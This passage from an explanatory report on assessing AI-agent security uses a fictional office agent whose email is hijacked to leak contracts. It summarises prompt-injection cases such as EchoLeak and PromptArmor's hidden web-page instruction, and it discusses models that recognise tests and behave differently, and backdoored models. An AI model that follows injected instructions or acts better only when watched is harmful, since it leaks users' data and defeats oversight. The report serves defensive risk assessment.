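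A useful description of a deployment therefore has three parts. The model is the particular version that produces the plans. The application is everything built around it, including the instructions, harness, memory and tools. The authority is what the agent may see and do, on whose behalf, and with whose approval. In the fictional examples below, the model and the fraudster's hidden instruction to send out the customer contracts stay the same.

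| Deployment | Application | Authority | What the fraudster could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A window into which an employee pastes the email | None | A misleading summary |
| Office agent with approval | Memory, file search and email tool | Reads contracts, but a person approves each message | The contracts, if that person approves without checking |
| Office agent | Memory, file search and email tool | Reads contracts and sends email freely | The contracts |
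| Office agent with payment rights | The same, plus a payment tool | Also pays invoices of up to €10,000 | The contracts and possibly money |

A test of the model alone cannot distinguish these cases. Anthropic notes that most security evaluation focuses on the model, but the agent's harness and environment determine how much damage a failure causes. Anthropic sells models, so it has some interest in drawing attention to the parts its customers control. Still, the table supports its point about damage, because the model is the same in every row.

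Some attacks do not involve the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a documented flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects models to local files and messaging services. One click by the user could let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Scores for resisting injection do not measure this kind of flaw, so an assistant could have a perfect score and still be vulnerable.

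Ghosh and colleagues' third challenge is impact quantification, which means judging how severe, plausible and far-reaching a discovered weakness would be. This is hard because an agent's actions may have consequences several steps later. If the office agent records a false delivery date, for example, a colleague may plan production around it and a customer may cancel an order. The tester would have to decide how far along that chain to count the losses.

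Giving an agent more authority also makes attacks more likely, because the agent becomes a more attractive target. Anthropic thinks most attackers still earn more from phishing and ransomware than from targeting agents, but expects this to change as agents gain access to more valuable data and actions. When the company deploying the agent adds payment rights, the tester's 8% might stay the same while the number of serious attempts rises. A risk estimate that accounts only for the greater impact would then be too low.

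The company can reduce much of this uncertainty by testing the whole deployment with its real tools and permissions but with dummy contracts. It can also limit the possible loss, without any new measurement, by reducing the agent's authority. It would still have to forecast how attackers will respond to a more valuable target.

### Assessments that go out of date

Ghosh and colleagues' fourth challenge is dynamic risk evolution, in which updates to an agent's model, tools or code can make an assessment obsolete soon after it is completed. If the tester reports 8% in January and the supplier replaces the model in March, the 8% is still correct for the January agent, but the company now runs a different one.

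A newer model is not necessarily as safe as the one it replaces. Researchers at Princeton University found that reliability did not rise steadily from one generation to the next. Between early 2024 and late 2025, models became considerably more accurate on standard tests, but an overall measure of their consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. A company that upgrades for better accuracy may therefore get a less consistent agent.

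An agent's tools can change without the company doing anything. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remotely hosted tool may alter it after a customer has approved it, so that a harmless tool starts returning manipulated text or collecting data. The agent cannot detect the change, but a company that installs a tool on its own computers can keep using a version it has inspected.

Memory is harder to hold constant in a test, because an agent that keeps notes changes through ordinary use. It can carry an injection from one session to the next, and it may also save a mistaken inference of its own. When it acts on either one weeks later, the filter has already let the original document through, and the action looks like normal reasoning from trusted information. Cybersecurity Dive reports that BSA, a software industry group, named retained information as one of four distinctive threats from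 agents in its comments to NIST. A test that begins with an empty memory will miss this danger, so the tester should also use a copy of the memory that the office agent has built up over several months.

The company can measure again after each change it knows about, and at regular intervals to catch changes it doesn't. If a tool operator makes an unannounced change at a random time between two quarterly tests, the company will rely on an outdated result for about 45 days on average. Monthly tests would cut this to about 15 days. Live monitoring might catch some changes sooner, but according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI identifies detecting gradual performance decline as a problem.

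More frequent testing can make the measurement more current, so this problem is mainly a gap in testing. However, a risk estimate for the coming year has to cover several versions of the agent that do not exist yet and cannot be tested, so its range should be wider than the range for today's agent.

### Missing records and incidents that nobody can reproduce

A company can learn only from past incidents it knows about. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, told CAISI that people across industries share their passwords and access keys with agents. Every log then attributes the agent's actions to the person. If an employee and the office agent share an account, investigators cannot tell from the log which of them sent contracts outside the company. The company can solve this particular problem by giving the agent its own account.

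Other evidence never reaches the ordinary logs. In the programme for a NIST workshop on AI incidents held on 14 May 2026 (NIST, 2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that established incident procedures still apply to agents but break down at specific points. One is detection, because some signs of an attack lie in the model's reasoning. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST warned in a later report on the workshop that tools for monitoring networks, devices and user accounts may miss prompt injections and changes in a model's behaviour. Participants wanted records of what happens at the reasoning stage.

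Even a known incident may be impossible to reproduce. The workshop report identifies this as a problem for forensic investigations, since an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. Suppose investigators replay a suspicious email to the office agent ten times, and the agent behaves properly each time. If the email has an 8% chance of hijacking the agent on any one attempt, all ten replays will still pass without a hijacking 43% of the time, so the investigators cannot conclude that the email is harmless.

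An agent's outside suppliers may hold the records that would help. Workshop participants noted that model providers, cloud companies and resellers often control technical records and the means of repair. They called for contracts with audit rights, commitments to preserve evidence and a duty to report incidents. The office agent's owner could demand these much more easily before signing a contract than after a leak.

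Alert counts are a poor substitute for good records. Li and colleagues point out that when harmless messages vastly outnumber malicious ones, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. If 40 of the office agent's 73,000 yearly emails contain an injection, a detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 36 correct alerts and about 730 false ones. A manager who reported all 766 alerts as attacks would overstate the true number by a factor of about 19.

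Missing records leave both the number of incidents and their causes uncertain. Better logging can fill most of this gap. Ghosh and colleagues recorded the inputs, outputs and intermediate tool use of each test run, and published 10,796 of these records. An organisation could keep similar records of live work, but it would have to store and protect a great deal of confidential text. The Technology Policy Institute notes that several respondents to CAISI considered the standards for such logging underdeveloped. Better logging today also will not reveal how often agents went wrong last year. Scarce data on incidents and losses makes yearly costs harder to forecast as well.

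### Harm without an attacker

Harms are even harder to count when the agent acts within its permissions. Anthropic describes a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user wants to delete only emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. This happens without an attack or a system failure. Li and colleagues mention similar harms from mistaken memories and from recovery procedures that repeat an action after circumstances have changed.

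Such cases fit poorly with existing definitions. Anthropic notes that US federal guidance defines a cybersecurity incident partly as an event that occurs "without lawful authority", but the user in this example gave the agent authority to delete email. Anthropic also describes an agent that has no access to personnel records but works out employees' salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information. Anthropic argues that this is not a technical breach of confidentiality, because the agent was allowed to read every document it used.

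That argument depends on whether confidentiality protects documents or information. Nothing went wrong if it protects documents, but if it protects information, the agent breaches confidentiality as soon as it tells the salaries to someone who should not know them. Two careful organisations could interpret confidentiality differently and report different numbers of incidents from identical logs.

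Reviewers who disagree about what counts as a security incident can report very different rates for the same agent. Suppose an office agent sends 6,000 replies in a month. In three of them it attaches the whole contracts folder, and in another 25 it includes more information about a customer's account than the question required. A reviewer who counts only the three gets a rate of 0.05%, while one who counts all 28 gets about 0.47%. More data would not resolve the difference, because the reviewers would still be counting different things.

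Princeton University researchers recommend setting explicit constraints for each deployment, then measuring how often the agent violates them and how serious the violations are. For example, a company might forbid its agent to send any document that the recipient has not asked for. Reporting frequency and severity separately keeps a hundred badly formatted replies from looking worse than one leaked contract.

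Rules like this let testing resolve part of the uncertainty, but they work less well for harms that depend on what the user meant. Anthropic acknowledges that whether an agent has failed often depends on the user's intention and the consequences, which no definition can fix in advance. Reviewers will sometimes have to ask the user, and the answer may depend on how things turned out.

NIST has begun to address both kinds of incident. *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides, proposes one line of work on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, and the new version could cover unintended actions that cause harm. If organisations adopt common categories, their incident counts will at least be comparable.

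### Agents that recognise a test

Every method so far assumes that an agent behaves roughly the same in tests as in real use. But some models can tell when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. They may notice that a test email comes from an implausible address, concerns a customer who appears in no other file, or resembles published examples of prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warned about this ability, which has become a practical obstacle to safety testing.

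This produces a systematic error rather than random variation. Suppose the office agent recognises three-quarters of the test emails as tests and ignores the instructions hidden in all of them, but treats the remaining quarter like ordinary mail. If its true hijacking rate at work is 8%, the tester will measure 2%. Using a hundred times as many test emails would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 8%.

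In this simple case, the true rate equals the measured rate divided by the share of tests that the agent fails to recognise, but the tester rarely knows that share. If the measured rate is 2%, the true rate is 4% when the agent recognises half the tests and 20% when it recognises nine-tenths. A test can also overstate the risk, because an agent that recognises an artificial exercise may follow a harmful instruction on the grounds that no real customer is involved.

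Making the test more realistic reduces the uncertainty. The tester could copy the style and timing of real suppliers' emails, fill the file system with believable documents, and avoid well-known attack phrases. With management's permission, the tester could also insert harmless injections into the agent's ordinary work, such as an instruction to add a particular word to a reply. If the agent follows these far more often at work than in the test environment, the test result is probably too low. However, a model may be more willing to add a word than to send out contracts, so harmless injections are an imperfect substitute for attempted theft.

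If models become observant enough, they might always be able to tell a safe test from real work, because the two have to differ somewhere. For example, a tester cannot let the agent send real contracts to a real criminal. Until testers can rule out that a model recognises their tests, they should treat a good result as evidence about its behaviour under test conditions, and give a wider range when they estimate its behaviour in real work. Limits on the agent's authority are especially valuable because an agent cannot send anything to a blocked address, whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

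### What shared data could settle

Developers and researchers have asked for common ways of measuring agents. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit organisation supported by AI companies, asked CAISI to develop repeatable methods for measuring resistance to prompt injection and reliability. According to the Technology Policy Institute's summary of the responses, Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents, and Lockheed Martin asked for a shared database of AI vulnerabilities. Riggs and colleagues report that respondents saw roles for government, including helping with information-sharing and standards. They also report wide agreement that security concerns are holding back the adoption of agents.

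Many of these respondents sell agents or would benefit from selling more of them, so they have reason to prefer voluntary measurement to binding rules, but their requests address real gaps. With a common test, the company could compare two suppliers' agents under the same conditions. It could use a shared database to learn about an attack before a fraudster tried it on the office agent. After a few years, researchers could check whether agents with better scores suffered fewer incidents, a check that Verendel found missing.

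Li and colleagues call for better benchmarks, arguing that "what cannot be measured cannot be systematically improved". But Princeton's researchers found that benchmarks with wrong answers or ambiguous tasks distorted their measurements, particularly of whether an agent's stated confidence matched its success. Li and colleagues also warn that fixed collections of attacks make defences look stronger than they are, as happened with the filter that blocked only familiar phrases. Ghosh and colleagues treat such a collection as a baseline check that a system is not trivially vulnerable to known techniques.

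## Assigning risks to the parts of an agent

Common benchmarks and shared attack databases do not exist yet, but a company can draw a component map of its agent. The map lists each part, what it can reach and who is responsible for it, and shows testers where to look first.

### Drawing the map

The first step is to list the agent's parts. The fictional office agent has an inbox, standing instructions, a model, a harness, a memory, a file search tool, an email tool, an account with certain permissions, and logs. The list should also record that nobody approves outgoing messages, because a missing safeguard is easy to overlook in a diagram of existing parts.

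Next, the mapmaker marks the trust boundaries, the places where data passes between sources or parts that the company trusts to different degrees. The most obvious one is where a stranger's email joins the developer's instructions in the model's input. File search crosses another, because a company folder may contain a document from a supplier. Memory also crosses one, because the agent may have copied a stranger's text into its notes.

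The mapmaker then attaches threats to each part, including failures that need no attacker, and gives each threat a safeguard and an owner. Naming an owner matters because an agent's parts often belong to different departments. The IT department may control the folders and the sales department the contracts, while nobody looks after the memory. Part of the office agent's map, with invented owners, might look like this:

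| Part | Trust boundary | Threat | Safeguard | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model input | Outside email joins the developer's instructions | The agent follows hidden instructions | Screen outside text and mark it as data | Agent developer |
| Memory | Notes may repeat a stranger's text | An injection lasts into later sessions | Limit what the agent may store and record each note's source | Agent developer |
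| File search | The agent's account reaches confidential folders | The agent retrieves contracts it doesn't need | Narrow the account's permissions | Head of sales |
| Email tool | Company data leaves the company | The agent sends out a contract | Require approval for attachments | Head of customer service |
| Model service | The supplier can replace the model | A new version contains a backdoor | Vet the supplier and retest after changes | Security officer |

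A company can start from a published framework. These frameworks differ mainly in what they count as a part of an agent, which affects the threats an assessor is likely to notice.

### Dividing an agent into layers

In February 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published MAESTRO, a framework for threat modelling, which means working out systematically how a system could be attacked or fail. Huang (2025) argued in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* that older methods miss much of what can go wrong with agents. Microsoft's STRIDE method, for example, covers six kinds of threat: impersonation, tampering, denial of one's actions, information disclosure, denial of service and gaining extra privileges. Huang considered STRIDE a good starting point but found it lacked specific guidance on poisoned training data, unpredictable decisions and interactions between agents.

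MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The right-hand column below shows one way to fit the office agent into these layers.

| Layer | One of its listed threats | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | A hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour | The model it buys |
| 2. Data operations | An attacker steals or alters stored data | Company files and memory |
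| 3. Agent frameworks | A software library contains malicious code | The harness |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | An attacker moves from one compromised machine to others | The servers it runs on |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs expose sensitive data | Test results and logs |
| 6. Security and compliance | An attacker evades an AI security tool | The email filter, if it uses AI |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | An attacker manipulates the agent's goals or its use of tools | The email service and its users |

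After splitting the system into layers and choosing the threats that apply, an assessor looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure in layer 4 and plants malicious data in the agent's data store in layer 2, which corrupts the next update of the model in layer 1. The assessor then rates each threat's likelihood and impact, plans safeguards, and monitors the system once the safeguards are in place.

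The layers are useful because they are broad. A company worried about fraudulent emails might not consider that its own logs could leak contracts, but going through layer 5 would lead it to check. Other parts are less relevant to a single office agent. Several of the 13 threats in layer 7, such as false reviews and manipulated prices, concern marketplaces of agents. Huang did not name prompt injection in any of the seven lists, but covered it in a separate discussion of agent designs, as a threat to conversational agents with few constraints. An assessor who used only the layers would have to recognise the fraudster's email as "agent goal manipulation" or something similar.

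The layer numbering is also inconsistent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released in June for open peer review, expands the framework to ten layers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) describes the underlying architecture, in which three layers cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, four cover agency, environment and execution, and three cover governance and accountability. Descriptions of the seven-layer version also differ. Layer 4 is deployment infrastructure in Huang's account but tool integration in ai-blackteam's *CSA MAESTRO*, a page for users of a security testing tool. An organization whose risk register records only "layer 4" could therefore send the wrong team to fix a problem.

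In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied MAESTRO to a prototype network-monitoring agent they had built. This shows that MAESTRO's layers can organise an assessment of a working system, but not that another team would have found the same threats. A year after MAESTRO appeared, Leath and Huang (2026) observed in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that companies were running agents in production without corresponding threat models.

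### Building register entries from capabilities

The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework comes from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) formed each risk by combining an element of the agent, a failure mode and a hazard.

An element can be a component, a feature of the design or a capability. The four components are the model, tools, instructions and memory. The design covers how agents work together, their roles and access controls, and monitoring. Capabilities are actions the agent can carry out autonomously. The framework names 13, including running code, managing files, making business transactions and sending official communications.

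Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to tools as a unit of analysis because the two do not match one to one. Several products let an agent search the web, while a single connector to the programming site GitHub lets it both read and change code. A company that wrote separate rules for every tool would have to revise them constantly. Capabilities are also easier for people without security training to understand.

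The failure mode is how things go wrong. The agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. The hazard is the resulting harm, which falls into one of four security categories or five safety categories. The 20 elements, 3 failure modes and 9 hazards give 540 possible combinations. Many make no sense, such as a tool malfunction in the agent's instructions. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support, and their draft register has 46. This filter keeps the register short, but it could exclude an attack that nobody has demonstrated yet. A company could keep a separate list of plausible threats that still lack evidence.

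The organisation then rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets a threshold for each. A risk needs specific controls only if it reaches both thresholds. Khoo and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that researches topics on the web. Its owner sets the thresholds at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which reduces the applicable risks from 38 to 10 and leaves 17 controls to adopt. These thresholds would exclude a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3. An organisation can avoid this by having someone review every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

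The following ARC-style entry covers the theft of contracts through the office agent. The ratings, thresholds and owner are invented, and the controls are adapted from the framework's draft register. Level 0 controls are fundamental requirements, and level 1 controls are standard ones that an organisation may adapt.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | OFFICE-07, version 3 |
| Risk | Hidden instructions in an outside email cause the agent to send customer contracts to an attacker |
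| Element | Capability: file and data management |
| Failure mode | External manipulation |
| Hazard | Security: data |
| Evidence | In a test, 40 of 500 emails hijacked the agent |
| Impact | 4 out of 5: contracts reveal prices and customer details, and customers may leave |
| Likelihood | 4 out of 5: anyone can email the agent, and an attacker needs no access to company systems |
| Relevance | Relevant: the company's threshold is 3 for both ratings |
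| Level 0 controls | Enclose outside text in markers and instruct the model to treat it as data; log the model's inputs and outputs |
| Level 1 controls | Restrict the agent to the contracts of the customer it is answering; require approval for every attachment |
| Residual risk | The fraudster may pose as a customer, the approver may not read the attachment, or the agent may copy a contract into the body of an email |
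| Related entries | Poisoned memory; excessive permissions; inaccurate official communications |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Review | Every quarter, and after any change to the model, tools or permissions |

The control levels indicate priority rather than effectiveness. Markers around outside text are a level 0 control, but a model can ignore them and follow the text. Restricting access is only a level 1 control, but it keeps most contracts out of the fraudster's reach even when a hijacking succeeds. The company should therefore adopt both controls and test the entry's residual risk instead of assuming that a full list of controls has made it small.

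### Linking risks to design choices

An assessor can use a layer map or a risk register on an existing agent. Someone designing an agent also needs to know how each design choice would change its risks. Kim and colleagues link their seven dimensions of flexibility to seven risks, numbered R1 to R7.

| Design dimensions | Risks they mainly affect |
|---|---|
| Trust in inputs, memory, tools | R1: many untrusted ways into the system |
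| Workflow | R2: following the wrong instructions; R3: uncontrolled flow of data; R4: hallucinations and other model mistakes |
| Access to sensitive data, actions, user interface | R5: leaks of private data; R6: unauthorised actions and corrupted data; R7: drained resources and denial of service |

Untrusted inputs (R1) give attackers more chances to exploit the model's weaknesses (R2 to R4), which lead to harmful consequences (R5 to R7). Kim and colleagues trace this sequence in EchoLeak, an attack that used a malicious document embedded in a company email and did not require the user to click on anything. The document came in through an untrusted interface (R1), caused data to flow through the agent's retrieval system without proper restrictions (R3), and sent private data to the attacker's server (R5).

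The office agent's developers could use these links to compare designs. Limiting the memory to one session would reduce R1 by removing one lasting source of untrusted text, but the fraudster could still steal contracts within a single session. Removing access to contracts would make R5 less serious but leave R1 unchanged. Setting the order of the agent's steps in advance would reduce R2, because injected instructions would have fewer opportunities to redirect the work.

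Kim and colleagues also match defences to risks. Input filters, for example, mainly address R1. Information flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go, addresses R3, R5 and R6. A company with only an input filter could see from this that it has no safeguard designed for the later stages of an attack.

The survey draws on 128 papers published between 2023 and October 2025, including 51 methods of attack and 60 of defence. This is a broad basis for deciding which links exist, but the survey doesn't estimate how strong they are. For example, it suggests that longer-lasting memory increases R1, but not whether the effect is larger than that of adding another tool. The dimensions also overlap in practice, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Giving an agent an email account changes its tools, its possible actions and the trustworthiness of its inputs at once.

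### Starting from safeguards

Google's Secure AI Framework includes a risk map and a short questionnaire about agents, the *Agent Risk Self Assessment*. Each of the seven questions covers a type of safeguard: a separate identity with limited access, clear records, human oversight, a model with built-in protections, limits inside tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing against prompt injection. The answers produce a report on two risks, rogue actions and disclosure of sensitive data. A rogue action is one that doesn't match the user's intent, whether an attacker or the model's own error caused it.

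The office agent's owner could answer the questions in a few minutes and would learn that human oversight was missing, but would learn much less about how well the other safeguards worked. The company has tested the agent against prompt injection, so it can answer yes to that question, even though the agent followed the injected instructions in 8% of the test emails. A company whose agent followed none would give the same answer. The questions are also about the agent as a whole, so a yes about limits inside tools may be true of the email tool but not of a payment tool added last week.

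Google presents the questionnaire as a way to start conversations and guide further research, and it works well for that. A security officer could also use it to map an agent's risks by answering all seven questions separately for each tool.

### Lists of threats

OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025). FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists several entries, including agent goal hijack, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of the trust between people and agents. According to the trade publication TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list draws on real incidents, and goal hijack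 means that malicious content changes an agent's objectives or decision path.

These entries describe what can go wrong but not where, which a component map shows. Goal hijack could begin in the office agent's inbox, files or memory, and each place needs its own safeguard. The list would stay the same if the company removed the agent's memory. It also doesn't assign owners or indicate how likely each threat is for a particular agent. OWASP rates severity with a separate numerical scoring system.

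The OWASP list is most useful for checking a map. An assessor can take each of the ten threats and look for the parts where it could occur, then take each part and look for threats that the list leaves out. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly aligns its ten-layer architecture with the list.

### One email on four maps

The fraudster's email, which makes the office agent send out a contract, has a place in all four frameworks:

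| Framework | Where the attack fits | How the framework describes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Goal manipulation and tool misuse in layer 7, then data theft in layer 2 | Data exfiltration, or data leakage across layers |
| ARC | Prompt injection through malicious files or data, under file and data management | A security hazard to data |
| Kim and colleagues | R1, then R2 and R3, then R5 | Leak of private data |
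| Google | Missing human oversight, with possible gaps in screening and tool limits | A rogue action and disclosure of sensitive data |

The frameworks describe the same outcome and recommend several of the same safeguards, including limited access, input checks, and monitoring. All except MAESTRO's 2025 description also recommend some form of human approval.

MAESTRO, ARC and the survey place the theft in different parts of the system. An organisation that assigns work by MAESTRO layer would probably give it to the email application team. Under ARC, it would go to whoever is responsible for the agent's file access. The survey's sequence starts with the inbox, so the owner of the email filter might get it. Each of these owners controls a useful safeguard, but nobody will act if each assumes that the entry belongs to someone else.

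The frameworks also divide the same event into different numbers of risks. The theft involves two of Google's risks and four of the survey's. It falls under at least three entries in the ARC register: injection through files or data, exposure of sensitive data, and overly broad permissions. If one department used Google's categories and another used ARC's, the second might seem to have a more dangerous agent only because its framework was more detailed.

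For the office agent, ARC is the most direct way to build a usable register because it connects each risk to controls. The survey better explains how the theft unfolds. The company could keep its register in ARC's format and use the survey's sequence to check that it has safeguards at every stage. MAESTRO would add most if the company ran its own servers, because it covers them in more detail than the other frameworks do.

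### Gaps and overlaps

An assessor can test a map's coverage by checking whether known problems have a place on it. Three of the frameworks have a place for a backdoor in a purchased model. MAESTRO puts it in layer 1, ARC has an entry for untrusted or compromised models, and Kim and colleagues list model poisoning as a method of attack. Google's questionnaire covers the model's protections against prompt injection but not where the model came from.

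Again, three of the four sources address harm without an attacker, such as an agent attaching the whole contracts folder to a reply. ARC has a failure mode for it, the survey covers it under model mistakes, and Google's definition of a rogue action includes accidents. MAESTRO's lists mostly describe attackers, although they also mention agents whose goals diverge from what people intended.

The risk of a careless approver is harder to assign to a part. ARC recommends human approval as a control for many risks, but it does not include people among its elements, and none of its 46 risks concerns an approver who clicks "yes" without reading. OWASP's entry on trust between people and agents comes closer to covering this risk. If the company adds an approval step, it should add the approver to the map as a part, with threats such as haste and deception.

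Kim and colleagues deliberately leave out attacks that reconstruct a model's training data, since working as part of an agent doesn't make them fundamentally worse. MAESTRO includes these attacks. A company that combines threats from several frameworks should check each framework's scope before treating an omission as a sign of low risk.

Overlapping entries also cause problems. ARC has separate entries for prompt injection through websites, through content on a computer screen, and through files or data, plus one for untrusted text in the agent's system instructions. None of them mentions email, so one assessor might file the fraudster's message under files or data and another under system instructions. Separate entries are useful for assigning safeguards, because a company protects a browser and an inbox differently. But the number of entries is a poor measure of total risk. Giving the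 agent web access adds an injection entry to its register, even though the underlying weakness, a model that may follow instructions in outside text, was already there.

### Agreement between assessors

A map is more trustworthy if two competent people working separately produce similar versions of it. The company could test for this agreement by giving two assessors the same description of the office agent and asking each to decide which of ARC's 46 risks are relevant.

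Suppose two assessors each mark 10 of the register's 46 risks as relevant, and 6 of these are the same. They also agree that 32 risks are not relevant, so they agree on 38 of 46, or 83%. Two people each picking 10 risks at random would agree on about 66% on average, mostly because both would leave out most of the register. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this chance agreement by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. In this example, kappa is (0.826 − 0.660) ÷ (1 − 0.660), or about 0.49, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Agreement is lower on the relevant risks, which matter most, as both assessors chose only 6 of the 14 that at least one considered relevant.

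There is no known study of this kind for any of the four frameworks. Khoo and colleagues state that theirs has not been evaluated empirically. The closest thing to an evaluation is a small pilot of software that automates their framework. In *ARCvisor*, Foo, Khoo and Lee (2025) described a tool that uses language models to read an agent's code or description, suggest its capabilities, and rate each risk for a person to review. Staff at their own organisation tried it on agents the organisation was considering using. In a survey afterwards, they rated it on average 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy, and all of them said it more than halved assessment time. One participant noticed that it had missed a capability.

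The time saved is a real advantage if it holds up, because an assessment that takes half as long is easier to repeat when the agent changes. But the accuracy score is the participants' own opinion of the draft, which is an easier test than comparing it with an independent assessment. Foo and colleagues also suggest that the tool will help teams work more consistently, although their survey did not measure consistency. Greater consistency would not show that the drafts are right, because two people who both accept the software's draft will agree even if it is wrong.

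Assessments can easily diverge, even within the ARC paper, which assesses the imaginary research agent in both its main text and its appendix. The main text lists RISK-009, on untrusted text in system instructions, among the ten relevant risks, but the appendix rates it 2 for impact and 1 for likelihood and marks it as not relevant. The appendix marks RISK-007, on unchecked inputs to tools, as relevant, but the main text leaves it out. The examples also refer to RISK-053 and RISK-054, though the draft register ends at RISK-046 and GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* also has 46 risks. The examples most likely use numbers from an earlier version. A company can prevent such confusion by never reusing an identifier and by recording the register's version in every assessment.

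Governments have still adopted the framework. Singapore's national guidance on agents refers organisations to it for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*. This is evidence that officials find the controls useful, but not that different assessors would apply them the same way.

### Harm that no single part causes

An assessor who rates each part separately can miss harm that depends on several of them. File search alone could show contracts only to employees, so the assessor might give it an impact of 2. An email tool without access to confidential files might also get a 2, and both ratings fall below the company's threshold of 3. An agent with both tools can send the contracts to a stranger, which the company rated 4.

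The frameworks differ in how they handle risks that arise from combinations of parts. Khoo and colleagues name interactions between capabilities as a common source of residual risk, but each entry in their register starts from one element. The company filed the theft under file management, so someone who looked up official communications in the draft register would find only misleading authorship and inaccurate promises. The entry above therefore has a field for related risks. MAESTRO includes a search for threats that cross layers, but the search may miss the theft if an assessor puts file search and email in the same layer. Kim and colleagues draw connections between their risks, which makes it harder to overlook that the model can process an untrusted email and a confidential file together. Google's questionnaire has no question about combinations.

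A company can add combinations of capabilities to its map by hand. ARC's 13 capabilities form 78 pairs and 286 groups of three, too many to examine carefully for every agent. But if the office agent has only six of them, they form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. The assessor can review these in an afternoon and pick out those that would let outside text influence the agent, give it access to something valuable and let it send that out. The list still does not show the order in which the agent uses its capabilities, which matters because a reply to a supplier can contain information from a contract only if the agent opened the contract first.

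## Following risks along attack paths

An attack path is the ordered series of steps by which an attacker's input leads to a harmful outcome. To steal a contract, the fraudster needs the office agent to take in a hidden instruction, follow it, open a contract and send it to an outside address. Unlike a list of parts, the path shows that blocking any one of these steps stops the theft, even if every other part stays as risky as before.

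### Attack trees and attack graphs

An attack tree starts with the harm and works backwards. The attacker's goal is at the root, and the branches below it are the ways to reach it. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them (an OR). Others are all necessary (an AND), sometimes in a fixed order. The security engineer Bruce Schneier described the method in a 1999 article. A small tree for the fictional office agent might look like this:

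- Steal a customer contract (all three steps, in order)
  - Get the agent to follow a hidden instruction (either way is enough)
    - Hide it in an email
    - Hide it in a document that the agent will find in a company folder
  - Get the agent to open a contract
  - Get the agent to send the contract outside the company

In an attack graph, each point is a step in an attack or a state of the system, and arrows show how one point leads to the next. Paths can split and rejoin, so a step that ten attacks share appears once, whereas separate trees for ten goals would repeat it.

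Attack graphs traditionally need more information than attack trees. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) note in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* that graphs rely on details such as known vulnerabilities and network access rules, which designers often lack until late in development. A designer can draw a tree from a rough plan and can still change the plan easily if the tree reveals problems.

### Two quick tests

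In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Checking an agent for these three takes a minute and needs no diagram. The office agent has all three, which gives an attacker a complete path for stealing data: untrusted content is the way in, private data is there to take, and external communication is the way out.

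Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes, among other cases, an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The security company PromptArmor hid an instruction in tiny print on a web page that looked like a technical guide. The model collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, then used a browser to send them to a malicious site.

Meta published a similar test, the Rule of Two, in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision. This covers more than Willison's test because an agent that makes payments or deletes files counts as changing things, even if it sends no data out.

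Both tests give a yes or no, so they can't show which of two failing agents is worse or how much a partial safeguard helps. They also depend on the assessor recognising every way that untrusted input can get in and data can get out, and even a calendar invitation or an image link can carry data out. Finally, they cover only attacks. An agent that reads only its owner's instructions passes both tests because it has no untrusted input, but it may still wreck a database by mistake.

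### MATRA, step by step

In *MATRA* (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment), Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) set out a fuller method, based on NIST's guide to risk assessment. An assessor works through four stages.

The assessor first draws a data flow diagram of the system's processes, data stores, outside parties and trust boundaries. The diagram lists the assets and shows how data can travel between them.

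The next step is to assess impact, before anyone discusses particular attacks. The assessor chooses which threat sources to consider, which may be people or accidents, and drops any attacker without a believable motive or a way to reach the system. For each remaining source and each asset, the system's owner rates the severity of a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The assessor then turns the serious combinations into impact scenarios, naming an asset and a concrete harm in each. For the office agent, one scenario would be "An outsider obtains customer contracts."

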